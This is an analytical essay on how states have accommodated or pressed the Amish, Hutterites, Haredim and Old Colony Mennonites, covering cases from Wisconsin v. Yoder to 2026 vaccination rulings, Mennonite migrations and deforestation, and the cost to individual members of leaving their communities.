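The parents finally won in the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). The case began in 1968, when school officials in New Glarus, Wisconsin, charged three fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, because their children, aged 14 and 15, had left school after eighth grade. State law required attendance until 16. The fathers' lawyer proposed part-time classes like those in Pennsylvania's compromise, but the state superintendent refused because he did not think this would be "substantially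 equivalent" to ordinary schooling. A county court fined each man $5.

Six of the seven justices who took part sided fully with the parents. Chief Justice Warren Burger's opinion goes through three steps:

1. The claim had to be religious. If the Amish had merely disliked modern values, as Henry David Thoreau did when he withdrew to Walden Pond, the Constitution would not have protected them. Burger found that their way of life came from a faith they had shared for almost three centuries.
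2. The law had to burden that faith seriously. John Hostetler, who had grown up Amish, testified that compulsory high school would eventually destroy the Old Order church in the United States. Wisconsin did not dispute this.
3. The state then had to show that it badly needed the extra one or two years of schooling. Wisconsin argued that school produces capable citizens and self-supporting adults. Burger accepted both aims but thought the Amish already met them. Nobody knew of any Amish person in Green County who had committed a crime or taken public assistance, and none were unemployed.

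Burger also wrote that religious orders had preserved important Western values in the Middle Ages by isolating themselves, so the majority should not assume that it was right and the Amish were wrong.

Chief Justice Warren Burger kept the ruling in Wisconsin v. Yoder narrow. He wrote that probably few other religious groups could make such a convincing case, and he distinguished it from cases where a practice harms a child's health or public safety. Justice Byron White agreed with the result but called the question close, and said he would have seen the case very differently if the Amish had refused all schooling.

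Justice William Douglas dissented in part because nobody had asked two of the three children what they wanted. Only Frieda Yoder had testified, and she said she left school because of her own religion. Douglas therefore voted for her father, but he wanted new hearings for Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy. He wrote that a child might want to be a pianist or an astronaut, and that ending a child's education early might leave the child's life "stunted and deformed". He thought hearings would be practical, since a 1968 survey had found only 256 school-age Amish children in Wisconsin.

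Burger replied that the state had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and had never claimed that any child wanted to stay in school. He also argued that two more years of compulsory schooling would largely decide a child's religious future. But keeping a child at home also influences that future, so this argument doesn't really answer Douglas. A hearing has a weakness too, because a 15-year-old who lives with her parents may not feel free to contradict them in court.

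The majority's evidence on departures was weak. Burger wrote that the record contained no specific evidence of people leaving the Amish, but White cited Hostetler's testimony that the church had lost members, and Douglas cited estimates that 30 to 50 percent left in some places. The Geauga figures for people born around 1930 are close to the lower estimate. Burger argued more convincingly that people who left would find jobs because they had practical skills and were used to hard work.

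Burger's description of the Amish was also out of date. He thought their beliefs required farming or closely related work, but Amish men in northern Indiana were already taking factory jobs (Johnson-Weiner 2015, *Old Order Amish Education*). Johnson-Weiner finds that the communities closest to his description are generally the least able or willing to provide an education that outsiders would call adequate. More progressive communities teach more subjects, but they are also preparing children to work among outsiders, the kind of contact the ruling was meant to spare them.

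The ruling nevertheless made it much easier for Amish communities to run their own schools. A directory for 1967–68 listed 217 Amish schools in the United States and Canada, and there were about 2,000 by 2012. Population growth explains part of the increase.

### Social Security

The Amish object to Social Security, the federal pension system, because they believe church members should support each other. Congress extended it to self-employed farmers in the 1950s, and many Amish refused to pay. In 1961 federal tax agents seized three horses from Valentine Byler, an Amish farmer in Pennsylvania, and sold them to cover his debt. Newspapers around the country covered the story.

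In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish from Social Security taxes. The law does not name them, but according to a footnote in *Yoder*, Congress wrote it with the Old Order Amish in mind. A religious group qualifies only if it has existed continuously since the end of 1950, opposes Social Security benefits on religious grounds and makes reasonable provision for its dependent members. Those who claim the exemption must give up the benefits.

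These conditions limit the cost of the exemption. Nobody can found a church today to avoid the tax, and the government owes no pension to people who don't pay in. But the exemption still costs other taxpayers something, because today's workers pay for today's pensions. The fast-growing Amish have many more workers than old people, so if they took part they would probably pay in much more than they took out.

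After Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security taxes in 1965, Amish employers still had to pay the taxes for their Amish workers. In *United States v. Lee* (1982), the Supreme Court ruled against an Amish carpenter who had refused, reasoning that the tax system could not work if every denomination could challenge it. In 1988 Congress extended the exemption to Amish people who work for other Amish. Because this exemption comes from Congress, Congress could also repeal it.

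### Hutterites and the state

Host societies have treated Hutterites more harshly. The American draft law of 1917 excused members of pacifist churches from fighting but required them to serve in the army in other roles. Jacob Wipf and the brothers David, Joseph and Michael Hofer, four Hutterites from South Dakota, refused to wear uniforms or obey military orders. A court-martial sentenced them to twenty years in prison, and the army held them at Alcatraz and then at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. Joseph and Michael died there a few weeks after the war ended, and guards dressed Joseph's body in the uniform he had refused to wear.

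Neighbors were hostile too. People near one colony drove off its cattle and sheep and sold them to buy war bonds. In 1918 most Hutterites moved to Canada, which in 1899 had promised them exemption from military service. But the Canadian government barred further Hutterite and Mennonite immigrants from 1919 to 1922.

Alberta, where many Hutterites settled, restricted their land purchases. Farmers complained that colonies bought up land, shopped little in nearby towns and took no part in local life. In 1942 the province banned land sales to Hutterites. The Communal Property Act of 1947 replaced the ban with a rule that limited new colonies to 6,400 acres and required them to be at least 40 miles from any other colony. This made it harder for growing colonies to divide, and some founded daughter colonies in Saskatchewan or Montana instead. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in 1969 as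 a law about property rather than religion. Alberta repealed it in 1973, soon after adopting its own bill of rights.

The most recent Hutterite case to reach the Supreme Court of Canada was about photographs on driving licenses. Some Hutterites believe that the Second Commandment forbids them to be photographed, and for years Alberta gave them licenses without photographs. In 2003 the province began requiring a photograph of every driver for a facial recognition database, to prevent identity theft. In *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), the court upheld the requirement by four votes to three. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin wrote for the majority that colony members who refused to be photographed could hire outside drivers.

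Justice Rosalie Abella, dissenting, noted that more than 700,000 Albertans had no driving license and so were not in the database. She argued that adding about 250 Hutterites would hardly make it more secure, while a colony whose members cannot drive to market or to a doctor loses much of its independence. She seems to have been right about the harm to the colony. But the majority compared the burden on the Hutterites with the benefit of the whole system, and a tiny group will nearly always lose that comparison.

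### Vaccination in New York

In 2019 New York ended a religious exemption from its school vaccination law that had existed since 1966. The change followed a measles outbreak at an Orthodox Jewish school, according to Anabaptist World's *Court again decides against Amish vaccine exemptions after Supreme Court ruling*, so the Amish lost the exemption because of an outbreak in another community. State auditors then found unvaccinated children at three Amish schools, and the health commissioner fined the schools $118,000 in total. Amish parents and schools sued in 2023.

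American judges use two tests when a law burdens religious practice. A law that is neutral toward religion and applies generally needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. Otherwise the state must show that the law serves a vital interest and restricts religion no more than necessary, a test called "strict scrutiny". In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a burden "of the same character" as the one in *Yoder* also triggers strict scrutiny, even if the law is neutral. The parents in that case had objected to storybooks with LGBTQ themes in Maryland classrooms.

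In December 2025, the Supreme Court told the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, to reconsider its ruling against the Amish on school vaccination in light of *Mahmoud*. The Second Circuit reached the same result in *Miller v. McDonald* (2026), decided on June 30. The Amish argued that a "tiny" population in remote places poses less risk than all the children in the state who have medical exemptions. The judges replied that nearly all the pupils in Amish schools are unvaccinated, and that legislators had been worried about such clusters. Measles, whooping cough and other diseases had recently spread in some Amish communities despite their isolation.

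On *Yoder*, the judges reasoned that a vaccination rule, unlike a high school, does not expose children to ideas that contradict their parents' faith. The Amish answered that parents can correct a lesson at home but cannot reverse a vaccination. The judges said this might make the burden greater but did not make it the same kind of burden as in *Yoder*. Parents could teach unvaccinated children at home, but the Amish consider learning in a group vital to a child's spiritual development.

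The distinction between kinds of burden is debatable, because an injection a family believes to be sinful is hardly a minor intrusion on its religion. The limits Burger set in 1972 are a stronger basis for the decision. He said no harm to public safety had been shown in *Yoder*, and he cited a 1905 ruling that upheld compulsory smallpox vaccination as a case where such harm mattered.

The Amish petitioned the Supreme Court again in October 2026. In *Round Two for Religious Freedom*, Siri (2026), one of their lawyers, quotes the petition as calling the Amish a "litmus test" of the country's commitment to religious liberty. That month New York's governor declared a measles emergency, with 92 cases since mid-July in what her office called "under-immunized, rural communities" (Lewis, 2026, *Gov. Hochul declares upstate NY measles outbreak a ‘disaster emergency’*). Pennsylvania had more than 1,000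 cases and five deaths, according to The Pulse of NH's *New York declares state disaster emergency over rising measles cases*.

On December 3 the Supreme Court refused a vaccine exemption to a Maine schoolboy whose father objected on religious grounds. Two justices would have granted the request, according to NPR's *Supreme Court rules against parent challenging state vaccine laws on religious grounds* (2026). This was an emergency request and the father's lawsuit continues, so the refusal is only weak evidence of how the justices will treat the Amish.

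### Orthodox schools and conscription

Strictly Orthodox Jews, or Haredim, also keep apart from the societies around them, but they outnumber the Amish and usually live in cities. Many Hasidic boys' schools in New York concentrate on religious texts and teach little English or mathematics. A state law from the 1890s requires private schools to be "substantially equivalent" to public ones. Former pupils complained in 2015 that dozens of schools were breaking it, and in 2023 city officials found that 18 were. The state's highest court upheld regulations for enforcing the law in June 2025, but the legislature had created easier ways to comply a month earlier and postponed full enforcement until the 2032–33 school year.

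In England, a judge ruled in 1985 that a strictly Orthodox school could prepare children mainly for life in their own community, as long as it did not prevent them from choosing another way of life later. This ruling is closer to Douglas's view than to Burger's. Some yeshivas for teenage boys have avoided inspection because they taught only religious subjects and so did not meet the legal definition of a school. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill, introduced in December 2024, was drafted to make full-time institutions of this kind register.

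Israel's dispute is over military service. In 1948 David Ben-Gurion, the first prime minister, let about 400 full-time religious students postpone the draft. Later governments, which often needed Haredi parties for a majority, removed the limit on numbers. By 2024 the number of students covered had grown nearly 160-fold, to about 63,000, while the population had grown about twelvefold. The High Court struck down successive laws that permitted these deferments, and the last one expired in 2023. In June 2024 the judges ruled unanimously that the government had no legal basis for failing to draft these students. In November 2025 they gave it 45 days to produce an effective enforcement policy.

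### Which explanation holds up?

People usually say open societies tolerate these communities because they are small, are peaceful, place little burden on others, have constitutional rights or enjoy public sympathy. The disputes above provide a rough test of these explanations.

| Dispute | Size of the group | Who bears the cost of an exemption | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutterite draft, 1918 | About 2,000 people | Families whose sons had to fight | Refused |
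| Amish Social Security, 1965 | Tens of thousands | Other taxpayers, very slightly | Granted |
| Amish high school, 1972 | 256 children in Wisconsin | Mainly the Amish children | Granted |
| Hutterite photographs, 2009 | About 250 drivers | The public, very slightly | Refused |
| Amish vaccination, 2026 | Three schools in the case | Amish children and people near them | Refused |
| Haredi draft, Israel | About 63,000 men in 2024 | Other conscripts and reservists | Allowed for decades, ruled unlawful in 2024 |

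The Hutterites were one of the smallest groups and fared worst, so small size alone does not secure toleration. Being small helps only when the burden of an exemption is spread over the whole country. A few hundred unvaccinated children in one valley can start an outbreak, and a few colonies can buy much of the land in one district.

Peacefulness makes a group easier to tolerate in peacetime but counts against it in wartime, when refusing to fight is the offense. Constitutional rights also matter, but their effect depends on how judges interpret them. The American guarantee of religious freedom had the same wording in 1918 and in 1966, when Amish parents were still losing in state courts, but by 1972 judges read it differently.

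Public sympathy probably influences toleration more than legal documents suggest. In 1965, photographs of Amish children running into an Iowa cornfield to escape officials embarrassed the state, which passed an exemption two years later. Johnson-Weiner describes a similar case from 2013, when a town assessor in upstate New York refused a tax exemption to an Amish school. The local state senator quickly intervened, pointing out that the refusal could be a public relations problem in an election year. The Hutterites never had as much goodwill, partly because people saw them as business competitors.

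The cases best fit the explanation that open societies tolerate these communities because they place little burden on outsiders. The exception is the dispute over Hutterites' driver's licence photographs, which the court decided by a single vote. An exemption also seems safer when the people who receive it give something up in return, as the Amish give up pensions.

Most of these protections would weaken if an enclave became large. If the Amish kept doubling every 22 years and the US population stayed at about 340 million, in about 150 years they would make up 14 percent of it, roughly the Haredi share of Israel's population today. Their exemption from Social Security would then keep a large share of the workforce out of the system, and millions of people would refuse to fight if there were a draft. Judges would still weigh religious freedom against the state's interests, but those interests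 would be much stronger.

A community could remain self-sufficient as it grows, and growth also brings votes. Israel's Haredi parties preserved the draft exemption despite repeated defeats in court, and politicians in New York seek the support of Hasidic voters, who vote as a bloc. A community with that much influence depends less on toleration, but its neighbors may resent it more. The Amish mostly do not vote, so they would have less of this political protection.

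Holmes County, Ohio, where roughly half the residents are Amish, shows that a large Amish population doesn't have to cause hostility. Johnson-Weiner mentions a public elementary school at Mount Hope where every pupil is Amish. But the county's Amish don't try to govern their neighbors, and they bring in tourists. The county also has no draft or pension system from which they would need exemption.

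## Why did conservative Mennonites keep migrating, and did it work?

Most Amish stayed when officials put pressure on their schools, but the ancestors of today's Old Colony Mennonites usually left the country. Some of their descendants reached the Peruvian rainforest in 2017. Each time, the migrants traveled in groups, bought land in large blocks and, where they could, got a written promise from the new government before moving.

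| Move | Dates | Known numbers | Main grievances |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Prussia to the Russian Empire | from 1789 | 342 families to one settlement in 1803–05 | Limits on buying land |
| Russian Empire to Manitoba | 1874–80 | about 7,000 people | Loss of separate administration and of exemption from military service |
| Canada to Mexico and Paraguay | 1920s | about 8,000 people | Compulsory English schooling |
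| Mexico to Belize | 1958 | three colonies | Threat of compulsory social security |
| Mexico to Bolivia | 1967–68 | four colonies | Land shortage, state demands, cars and rubber tires |
| Bolivia and Belize to Peru | 2017 | four colonies | Worldly influences in the older colonies |

### The charter of privileges

Mennonites call the written promise a Privilegium. It usually covered freedom of worship and exemption from military service and swearing oaths, and Mennonites increasingly asked for control of their schools too. Urry's *A History of the Mennonites' Russian Privilegium* explains that such charters were common in Europe before modern states, and Mennonites had to get theirs renewed when a new ruler took over.

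According to Taylor Hansen's *Las migraciones menonitas al norte de México entre 1922 y 1940* (2005), the Polish king Sigismund II gave one to Mennonites near Danzig in the sixteenth century because he admired their skill at draining wet land. After Prussia took over the area in 1772, the Lutheran Church persuaded the new government to restrict Mennonite land purchases. Russia had conquered the steppe north of the Black Sea and wanted farmers there, so in 1786 it sent a recruiter to Danzig. A contemporary quoted in *Duke of Richelieu and Molotschna* (2023) noted that the 942 people who arrived in 1804 brought 52,591 ducats in cash, and urged the government to attract as many more as possible.

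Plett Foundation's *The Bartsch-Hoeppner Privilegium* explains that officials never entered Russia's first agreement with the Mennonites, from 1787, in the empire's collected laws. They did include Tsar Paul I's charter of 1800. But one tsar's law could not bind the next, and in 1870 the government put the colonies under ordinary administration and made Mennonites liable for military service.

The United States refused to negotiate a group charter, but Canada, which had just acquired its western territories, was more willing. In 1873 John Lowe, the secretary of the Department of Agriculture, wrote to the Mennonite delegates to confirm an "entire exemption from military service" and the reservation of eight townships (Lowe 2024, *Letter from John Lowe to the Mennonite Delegates from Russia to Manitoba*). The delegates also understood that they could run their own schools. But the Manitoba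 Act of 1870 had given the province power over education, so the federal government had promised something it did not control.

### The Canadian school laws

The province took control of education in stages. It placed all schools under its education department in 1890, and for a time Mennonite villages had public schools that taught in both German and English. Mennonite Heritage Archives' *A Quest for Freedom of Education* recounts that every school had to fly the Union Jack from 1907. In March 1916, during the war with Germany, Manitoba made attendance compulsory and English the only language of instruction. By the fall of 1918 the Mennonites' private schools had closed. Two appeals in Manitoba failed, and so did one to the Privy Council in London, then the highest court for Canadian cases.

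Taylor Hansen thinks most Mennonites, even the Old Colony group, would probably have accepted the bilingual schools if not for the war. That is plausible for the less strict groups but harder to believe of the Old Colony, whose members had decided around 1880 to keep the old ways and saw school as the main way to pass them on. Some parents also feared that the public curriculum would teach militarism and nationalism, according to Pier 21's *Mennonites and Canadian Accommodation*.

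Saskatchewan's premier, William Martin, had campaigned in 1916 on English-language schools, and his government prosecuted parents who kept their children at home. The province brought more than 5,400 prosecutions (Mennonite Heritage Archives, *Mennonites Banned from Canada*). Officials there and in Manitoba jailed people and seized farm implements, horses, cattle and food. In 1920–21, eleven Mennonite districts paid $26,000 in fines and court costs, enough to build and furnish five one-room schools with houses for the teachers (Plett Foundation, *The Mennonite Problem*). Community leaders petitioned the provinces to honor the 1873 letter, without success (Friesen 2022, *Emigration to Mexico*).

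### What Mexico promised in 1921

The Old Colony had sent scouts to South America as early as 1919. Argentina turned them down because it already attracted plenty of immigrants without offering privileges. Delegates who visited Paraguay in 1921 found six million acres available in the Chaco, a dry and thinly populated region in the west, and a government that was already passing the exemptions into law (*In Search of Country* 2023).

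Mexico came up through a real-estate agent in Saskatchewan, who knew a brother-in-law of President Álvaro Obregón. Obregón received a Mennonite delegation in February 1921. He hesitated over schools that taught only in German, because he thought the settlers would eventually see the advantage of adding Spanish. The delegates explained why they would not, and he gave way. His letter of February 25 guaranteed them:

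1. exemption from military service
2. exemption from all oaths
3. freedom of religion
4. their own schools with their own teachers
5. the right to manage their property by their own rules

Several of these guarantees contradicted the Mexican constitution of 1917, which restricted church schools. Obregón told a journalist that the exemption from military service was not really a privilege, since no foreigner living in Mexico had to serve. That reasoning would not have applied to the settlers' children born in Mexico.

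Obregón had several reasons to agree. Ten years of revolution had ruined much of Mexico's farming, and he wanted to improve the country's image abroad, since the United States had not yet recognized his government. His ministers also preferred immigrants of European descent and openly tried to keep out Chinese, Indian and Black settlers. Because the Mennonites were Canadians, they seemed safer near the northern border than Americans.

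The Zuloaga family, who owned a huge estate in Chihuahua, were also keen to sell because they feared that land reform would force them to give it up. In September 1921 they sold 225,000 acres to the Old Colony. A railroad company that expected more freight had carried the Mennonite inspectors for free in a Pullman car. The first six trains left Canada in March 1922 with families, livestock and machinery.

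Sharecroppers who had worked the estate for the Zuloagas still lived on the land and thought they had a better claim to it than foreigners did. In 1921 the governor of Chihuahua had provisionally assigned more than 7,000 hectares to 145 of these families, but the authorities withdrew the grant because of the sale. Obregón's government gave some of the local people other Zuloaga land in 1924, but many still resented the newcomers. Thieves also robbed the colonies, and some colonists armed themselves and organized night patrols despite their pacifism.

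### How the promise eroded

Obregón's successor, Plutarco Elías Calles, stopped giving Mennonites colonization permits within a month of taking office in 1924, and then imposed tariffs on their imports and exports. But he visited the colonies in November 1925, after their best harvest so far, and dropped the tariffs. He also spared them the anti-church laws of 1926. The colonies' trade was turning the nearest railroad stop into a market town with banks and hotels, and Taylor Hansen believes this is what changed Calles's mind.

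The more serious threat came in 1935, when the government ordered all Mennonite schools to close because they did not follow the new program of "socialist education". Mennonite leaders wrote to President Lázaro Cárdenas that they would have to look for another refuge and sent delegates to inspect land in Canada. In December Cárdenas ordered the schools to reopen, though state officials ignored him until he repeated the order the following June.

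The threat to leave worked in Mexico after failing in Saskatchewan, probably because Mexico still wanted the settlers for their farms, while Saskatchewan mostly wanted their children to become English-speaking Canadians. The threat might have failed in Mexico too if Cárdenas had refused to give in, since the colonists would have faced the same public schools in Canada as before.

Later pressure led some people to leave. In 1955 Mexico considered including Mennonites in its social security system. The government of Belize, then a British colony, heard of their unease, invited a delegation and later offered them full privileges. Concern about Mexican military service and schooling also contributed to the moves to Bolivia in the 1960s and Argentina in the 1980s, as did drought and land shortage.

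Argentina had given no official Privilegium, only informal assurances. When it later required children born in the country to learn in Spanish from state materials, several families moved on to Bolivia, according to *Pious pioneers* (le Polain de Waroux, Neumann and colleagues, 2020). Thousands of Mennonites had migrated in response to similar school requirements in the 1920s.

### Who left and who stayed

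In these migrations, the members most attached to the old rules left and the more accommodating ones stayed behind, whereas in an Amish settlement the less committed members are the ones who leave. In both cases, the community that kept the old rules lost its less committed members.

About a third of the Mennonites in Russia emigrated in the 1870s, and only about a third of those chose Canada. Starting a farm in Manitoba took little money, so Canada attracted the poorer and more conservative families. In the 1920s some 13 percent of Canada's Mennonites moved to Mexico. Multiplying the three shares implies that the settlers in Mexico descended from about 1.4 percent of the Mennonites in Russia in 1870. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because Canada's total included many Mennonites whose ancestors had never lived in Russia.

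Three conservative groups in Manitoba faced the same school laws and responded differently. The Old Colony organized the first migration, and the Sommerfelder followed within months. The Kleine Gemeinde ("little congregation") stayed, since six of its seven villages had already accepted public school districts by 1903. Within the Old Colony, most members from Manitoba and the Swift Current district of Saskatchewan moved to Mexico, but most of those from the Hague-Osler district stayed in Canada, even though they lived under the same school law as the Swift Current group.

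This sorting makes it hard to judge whether migration itself protected the community's values. People who move two thousand miles to keep their children out of English schools would probably have raised traditional children anywhere. The Hague-Osler families would make a good test. If the descendants of those who stayed gave up Low German and plain dress much sooner than the descendants of those who left, moving probably did more than sort people who already differed.

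The sorting was also incomplete. More than 40,000 Mennonites had returned to Canada from Latin America by 2004, several times as many as had left in the 1920s. Others traveled between Mexico and Canada for seasonal work. Le Polain de Waroux and colleagues note that this travel put pressure on the Mexican colonies to modernize, so the migrants' descendants brought back some of the influences their grandparents had moved to avoid.

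### Language, schools, tires and splits

Language is the clearest success. The colonies still speak Low German after a century among Spanish speakers. In the period Taylor Hansen studied, they kept Spanish out of their schools and opposed marriages with Mexicans. Their ancestors had been less resistant in Prussia, where they gradually gave up Dutch for the Low German of their neighbors (Mennonite Heritage Archives' *The Old Colony Mennonites*).

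They also kept control of their schools, except during the closure of 1935–36. Not everyone in the colonies now considers this a success. Some Mennonites in Mexico have asked for better schooling to give their children more choices. The mass rapes in Bolivia's Manitoba Colony also drew the world's attention to the dangers of isolation.

Moving did much less to keep out technology. Conservative colonies forbid rubber tires on tractors because a tractor with steel wheels can hardly be driven to town. A man who moved from Mexico to Bolivia in 1967 recalled that when people began using rubber tires, "everything fell apart and we left". The strictest colonies still reject rubber tires, while members of others own smartphones and pickup trucks. Other Mennonites regard the 280 families of Campo Chihuahua, a liberal Bolivian colony, as rebels (Mongabay's *Expansion of Mennonite farmland in Bolivia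 encroaches on Indigenous land* 2023).

These disagreements have repeatedly produced new colonies. In 1966, less than ten years after the colony of Spanish Lookout was founded in Belize, thirty conservatives left because it had adopted mechanical farm equipment. Other Belizean dissidents founded Barton Creek in the late 1960s and Little Belize in 1979. In 2017, some families from Little Belize moved to Peru.

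*Village Among Nations* (Loewen 2013) treats the Mennonite diaspora as a single village spread over several countries. Relatives in Bolivia, Mexico and Canada keep in touch through letters, visits and a German-language newspaper, the *Mennonitische Post*. In a review of the book, Epp (2015) concludes that traditionalists are not static and may even be more dynamic than modern Mennonites, since they keep moving and reconsidering how far to go along with the modern world.

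Loewen's account fits the evidence better than the idea that these Mennonites have simply stood still. It also suggests why the network has lasted. A family that finds its colony too lax or too strict can usually move to another where people speak the same language and may be relatives, so people can disagree over rules such as those on tires without leaving the Mennonites.

Each new refuge lasted a shorter time before some Mennonites left again. They had been in the Danzig area for more than two centuries when the first of them left for Russia. The next major departure came after 85 years, the one after that after 48, and the move from Mexico to Belize after 36. Only part of the population left each time, and most of those in Mexico have stayed. But modern governments seem to reach remote settlements faster than the tsars did.

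The colonies also shorten their own isolation by building roads and showing that remote land can produce crops, which draws other farmers. When Mennonites from Belize founded a colony in Bolivia in 1975, the nearest developed farmland was 250 kilometers away. By the 2000s, outsiders were farming the land around it.

### Mapping the colonies

Le Polain de Waroux and colleagues made the first map of every Mennonite colony in Latin America. They combined published atlases, colony maps and sixteen years of the *Mennonitische Post* with satellite images, where a colony's long, narrow fields are easy to recognize. They found 214 colonies covering about 3.9 million hectares, more than the land area of the Netherlands, and at least 14 others that had dissolved.

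| Country | Colonies | Area (hectares) | First colony | Average founding year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | 25 | 1,830,000 | 1927 | 1974 |
| Bolivia | 90 | 1,017,000 | 1954 | 1999 |
| Mexico | 65 | 833,000 | 1922 | 1990 |
| Belize | 14 | 71,000 | 1958 | 1983 |
| Argentina | 6 | 60,000 | 1986 | 2006 |
| Colombia | 4 | 28,000 | 2016 | 2018 |
| Peru | 4 | 12,000 | 2017 | 2017 |
| Brazil | 3 | 9,000 | 1930 | 1961 |
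| Uruguay | 3 | 4,000 | 1950 | 1952 |

Refugees from the Soviet Union founded several of the colonies in Paraguay and the early ones in Brazil and Uruguay, so not all of these colonies descend from the migration out of Canada. Paraguay's colonies are few but hold a lot of land because they could expand where they were. The largest, Menno, grew from about 55,000 hectares in 1926 to 700,000 in 2007 by buying cheap land nearby. In Bolivia and Mexico, colonies that ran out of land more often founded new ones elsewhere.

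The study also shows that the reasons for founding colonies have changed. Aid workers from the Mennonite Central Committee asked leaders in Bolivia why their colonies began, and many gave more than one reason. Of the colonies founded by migrants from abroad, 85 percent began at least partly for cultural or religious reasons and 38 percent because of land shortage. For colonies founded by Bolivian Mennonites, the figures were 13 percent and 83 percent. Most of the recent colonies are of the second kind. Leaders might be expected to prefer giving a religious reason to an economic one, so the 13 percent figure is fairly believable.

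### Forests and the next refuge

Population growth has put the colonies in conflict with people who want to preserve the forest. In Bolivia, Mennonite soy farms have been a main driver of deforestation in two departments, according to Mongabay's *Bolivia has a soy deforestation problem. It's worse than previously thought* (2023). The ecologist Timothy Killeen estimates that Mennonite settlements have cleared about one million hectares of forest there (De West's *Suriname moet in dialoog met mennonieten om ontbossing te voorkomen*, 2026). That is nearly the total area of the Bolivian colonies on the 2020 map, so the estimate may be too high unless the colonies have grown considerably since then or almost all of their land was once forest. In Peru, the area cleared around Mennonite colonies grew from nothing in 2017 to more than 8,660 hectares by 2024 (Mongabay's *Deforestation around Mennonite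 colonies continues in Peruvian Amazon*).

The Mexican government once sent troops to protect the settlers, but it now sends environmental inspectors. Officials in Quintana Roo mainly blame Mennonite farming for the loss of more than 30,000 hectares of forest since 2017, according to Diario Imagen's *Selva y manglares del sur enfrentan crisis ambiental* (2026). In Campeche, Maya beekeepers say that land clearing and pesticides are killing their bees (Por Esto's *De Europa a la selva maya*).

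In Colombia, prosecutors have charged twelve Mexican Mennonites with illegally felling more than 110 hectares of native forest between 2016 and 2021. Regeneración's *Colombia* (2025) reports that the settlers bought about 32,000 hectares. The Sikuani, an Indigenous people, claim part of that land and say armed groups drove them from it. The national land agency wants to recover several of the properties because it believes they were public land. Le Polain de Waroux and colleagues had described the land as already developed for farming. Both accounts could be right, since the forest allegedly felled is about 0.3 percent of the purchase.

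Killeen says most colonies bought their land legally, so ordinary enforcement does little to stop them from clearing it. He recommends that governments and conservation groups work with the colonies instead and appeal to their religious belief in stewardship. That might slow the clearing, but it would not reduce the number of young couples who need farms. If the Bolivian colonies do have about 100,000 people, they have roughly 10 hectares per person. If they grew as fast as the Amish and kept the same amount of land per person, they would need another million hectares within about 22 years.

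Keeping fixed values by emigrating therefore depends on finding a government that offers cheap land and cares more about attracting farmers than about protecting forest or making schools uniform. Argentina, Brazil, Peru and Colombia have taken Mennonite settlers without granting a formal Privilegium, so newcomers there have even less to appeal to than the settlers of 1922 had. Brazilian law also effectively bars the colonies from buying land in frontier regions (Mongabay's *It's time to engage Mennonite communities to reduce deforestation in Latin America* 2026).

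Suriname may be the next destination. Mennonites from Belize have shown interest in about 24,000 hectares in the country, which is still mostly forest. Its government wants to grow more food while presenting Suriname abroad as a country that absorbs more carbon than it emits.

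## How free are members to leave?

Whole colonies of Mennonites have left Canada, Mexico and Bolivia when they could no longer accept the laws or habits around them. Individuals find it harder to leave their community. No law stops an adult from walking out of an Amish settlement, a Hutterite colony or a monastery, but a person who leaves needs money, enough schooling to find work, a language that employers speak, some idea of how outsiders live, and somewhere to sleep. Relatives would normally help with all of this, though people who leave often lose those relationships.

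These means differ a good deal between communities, as a rough comparison shows.

| Person leaving | Property | Schooling | Language | Response of the community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, before baptism | Own savings, but parents may withhold an inheritance | Eighth grade | Fluent English | No formal penalty |
| Amish, after baptism | Own savings, house or business | Eighth grade | Fluent English | Excommunication and shunning |
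| Hutterite | Nothing by right | Usually to 15 or 16 | Fluent English | Loss of membership and home, though colonies take back people who repent |
| Old Colony Mennonite in a strict Bolivian colony | Own savings or farm, usually under the husband's control | Six or seven years | Low German, with some Spanish among the men | Excommunication |
| Monk or nun with perpetual vows | Little or nothing | Usually complete | The host society's | Release from vows, if church authorities agree |

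### The Amish before and after baptism

Amish teenagers begin rumspringa ("running around") at 16, according to Amish America's *Rumspringa & Amish Youth (Myths & Realities)*. They have not joined the church, so it cannot discipline them, and some wear ordinary clothes, drink or buy a car. In 1998 two young Amish men in Pennsylvania pleaded guilty to dealing drugs. Lucy Walker's documentary *Devil's Playground* (2002) made the wilder version of rumspringa famous. Most teenagers are much tamer. They live with their parents, go to work, and spend Sunday evenings singing hymns with a youth group, where many find a husband or wife.

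Even the wilder version of Rumspringa teaches little about life outside. A boy who drinks at parties with other Amish boys learns something about how outsiders spend a Saturday night, but hardly anything about how they train for a job, rent an apartment or make friends. He also knows that everyone expects him to come back.

Someone who decides against baptism loses some contact with family and neighbors but faces no official punishment. If someone leaves after baptism, ministers visit and ask them to repent. If that fails, the congregation excommunicates them. Members then refuse to eat or do business with the person, as the Dordrecht Confession requires, and also refuse rides and goods from them. Members may still talk to the person and help in an emergency. A person who confesses before the congregation can return. Greksa and Korbin write that shunning often cuts people off from their families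 completely.

The Amish vary in how they treat people who leave after baptism. Caroline Faulkner, a sociologist at Franklin & Marshall College who interviews former Amish people, has met some who avoided excommunication and others who remain close to their families although the church shuns them. An Old Order member from Holmes County, commenting on Faulkner's account, said that the Swartzentruber Amish, who are among the strictest, shunned people merely for moving to his church.

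A doubtful twenty-year-old would therefore do best to put off baptism, but that also means putting off marriage.

Courts have rarely interfered with shunning. In 1947 Andrew Yoder, an Ohio farmer, sued the leaders of his former church for shunning him after he moved to a more liberal congregation. He had moved so that he could own a car and take a sick daughter to her doctor. A jury awarded him $5,000. American courts have since generally protected shunning as a religious practice, notably in a 1987 case about Jehovah's Witnesses.

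### Hutterites and Hofer v. Hofer

A Hutterite gives up all private property on joining the church. *Wipf v. The Queen* (Federal Court of Appeal, 1975) reproduces the articles of an Alberta colony, which require members to hand over everything they own and anything they later inherit, and to work without pay. If they leave, or if the colony expels them, they have no claim to any of it, including what they brought in. Their heirs and creditors have no claim either.

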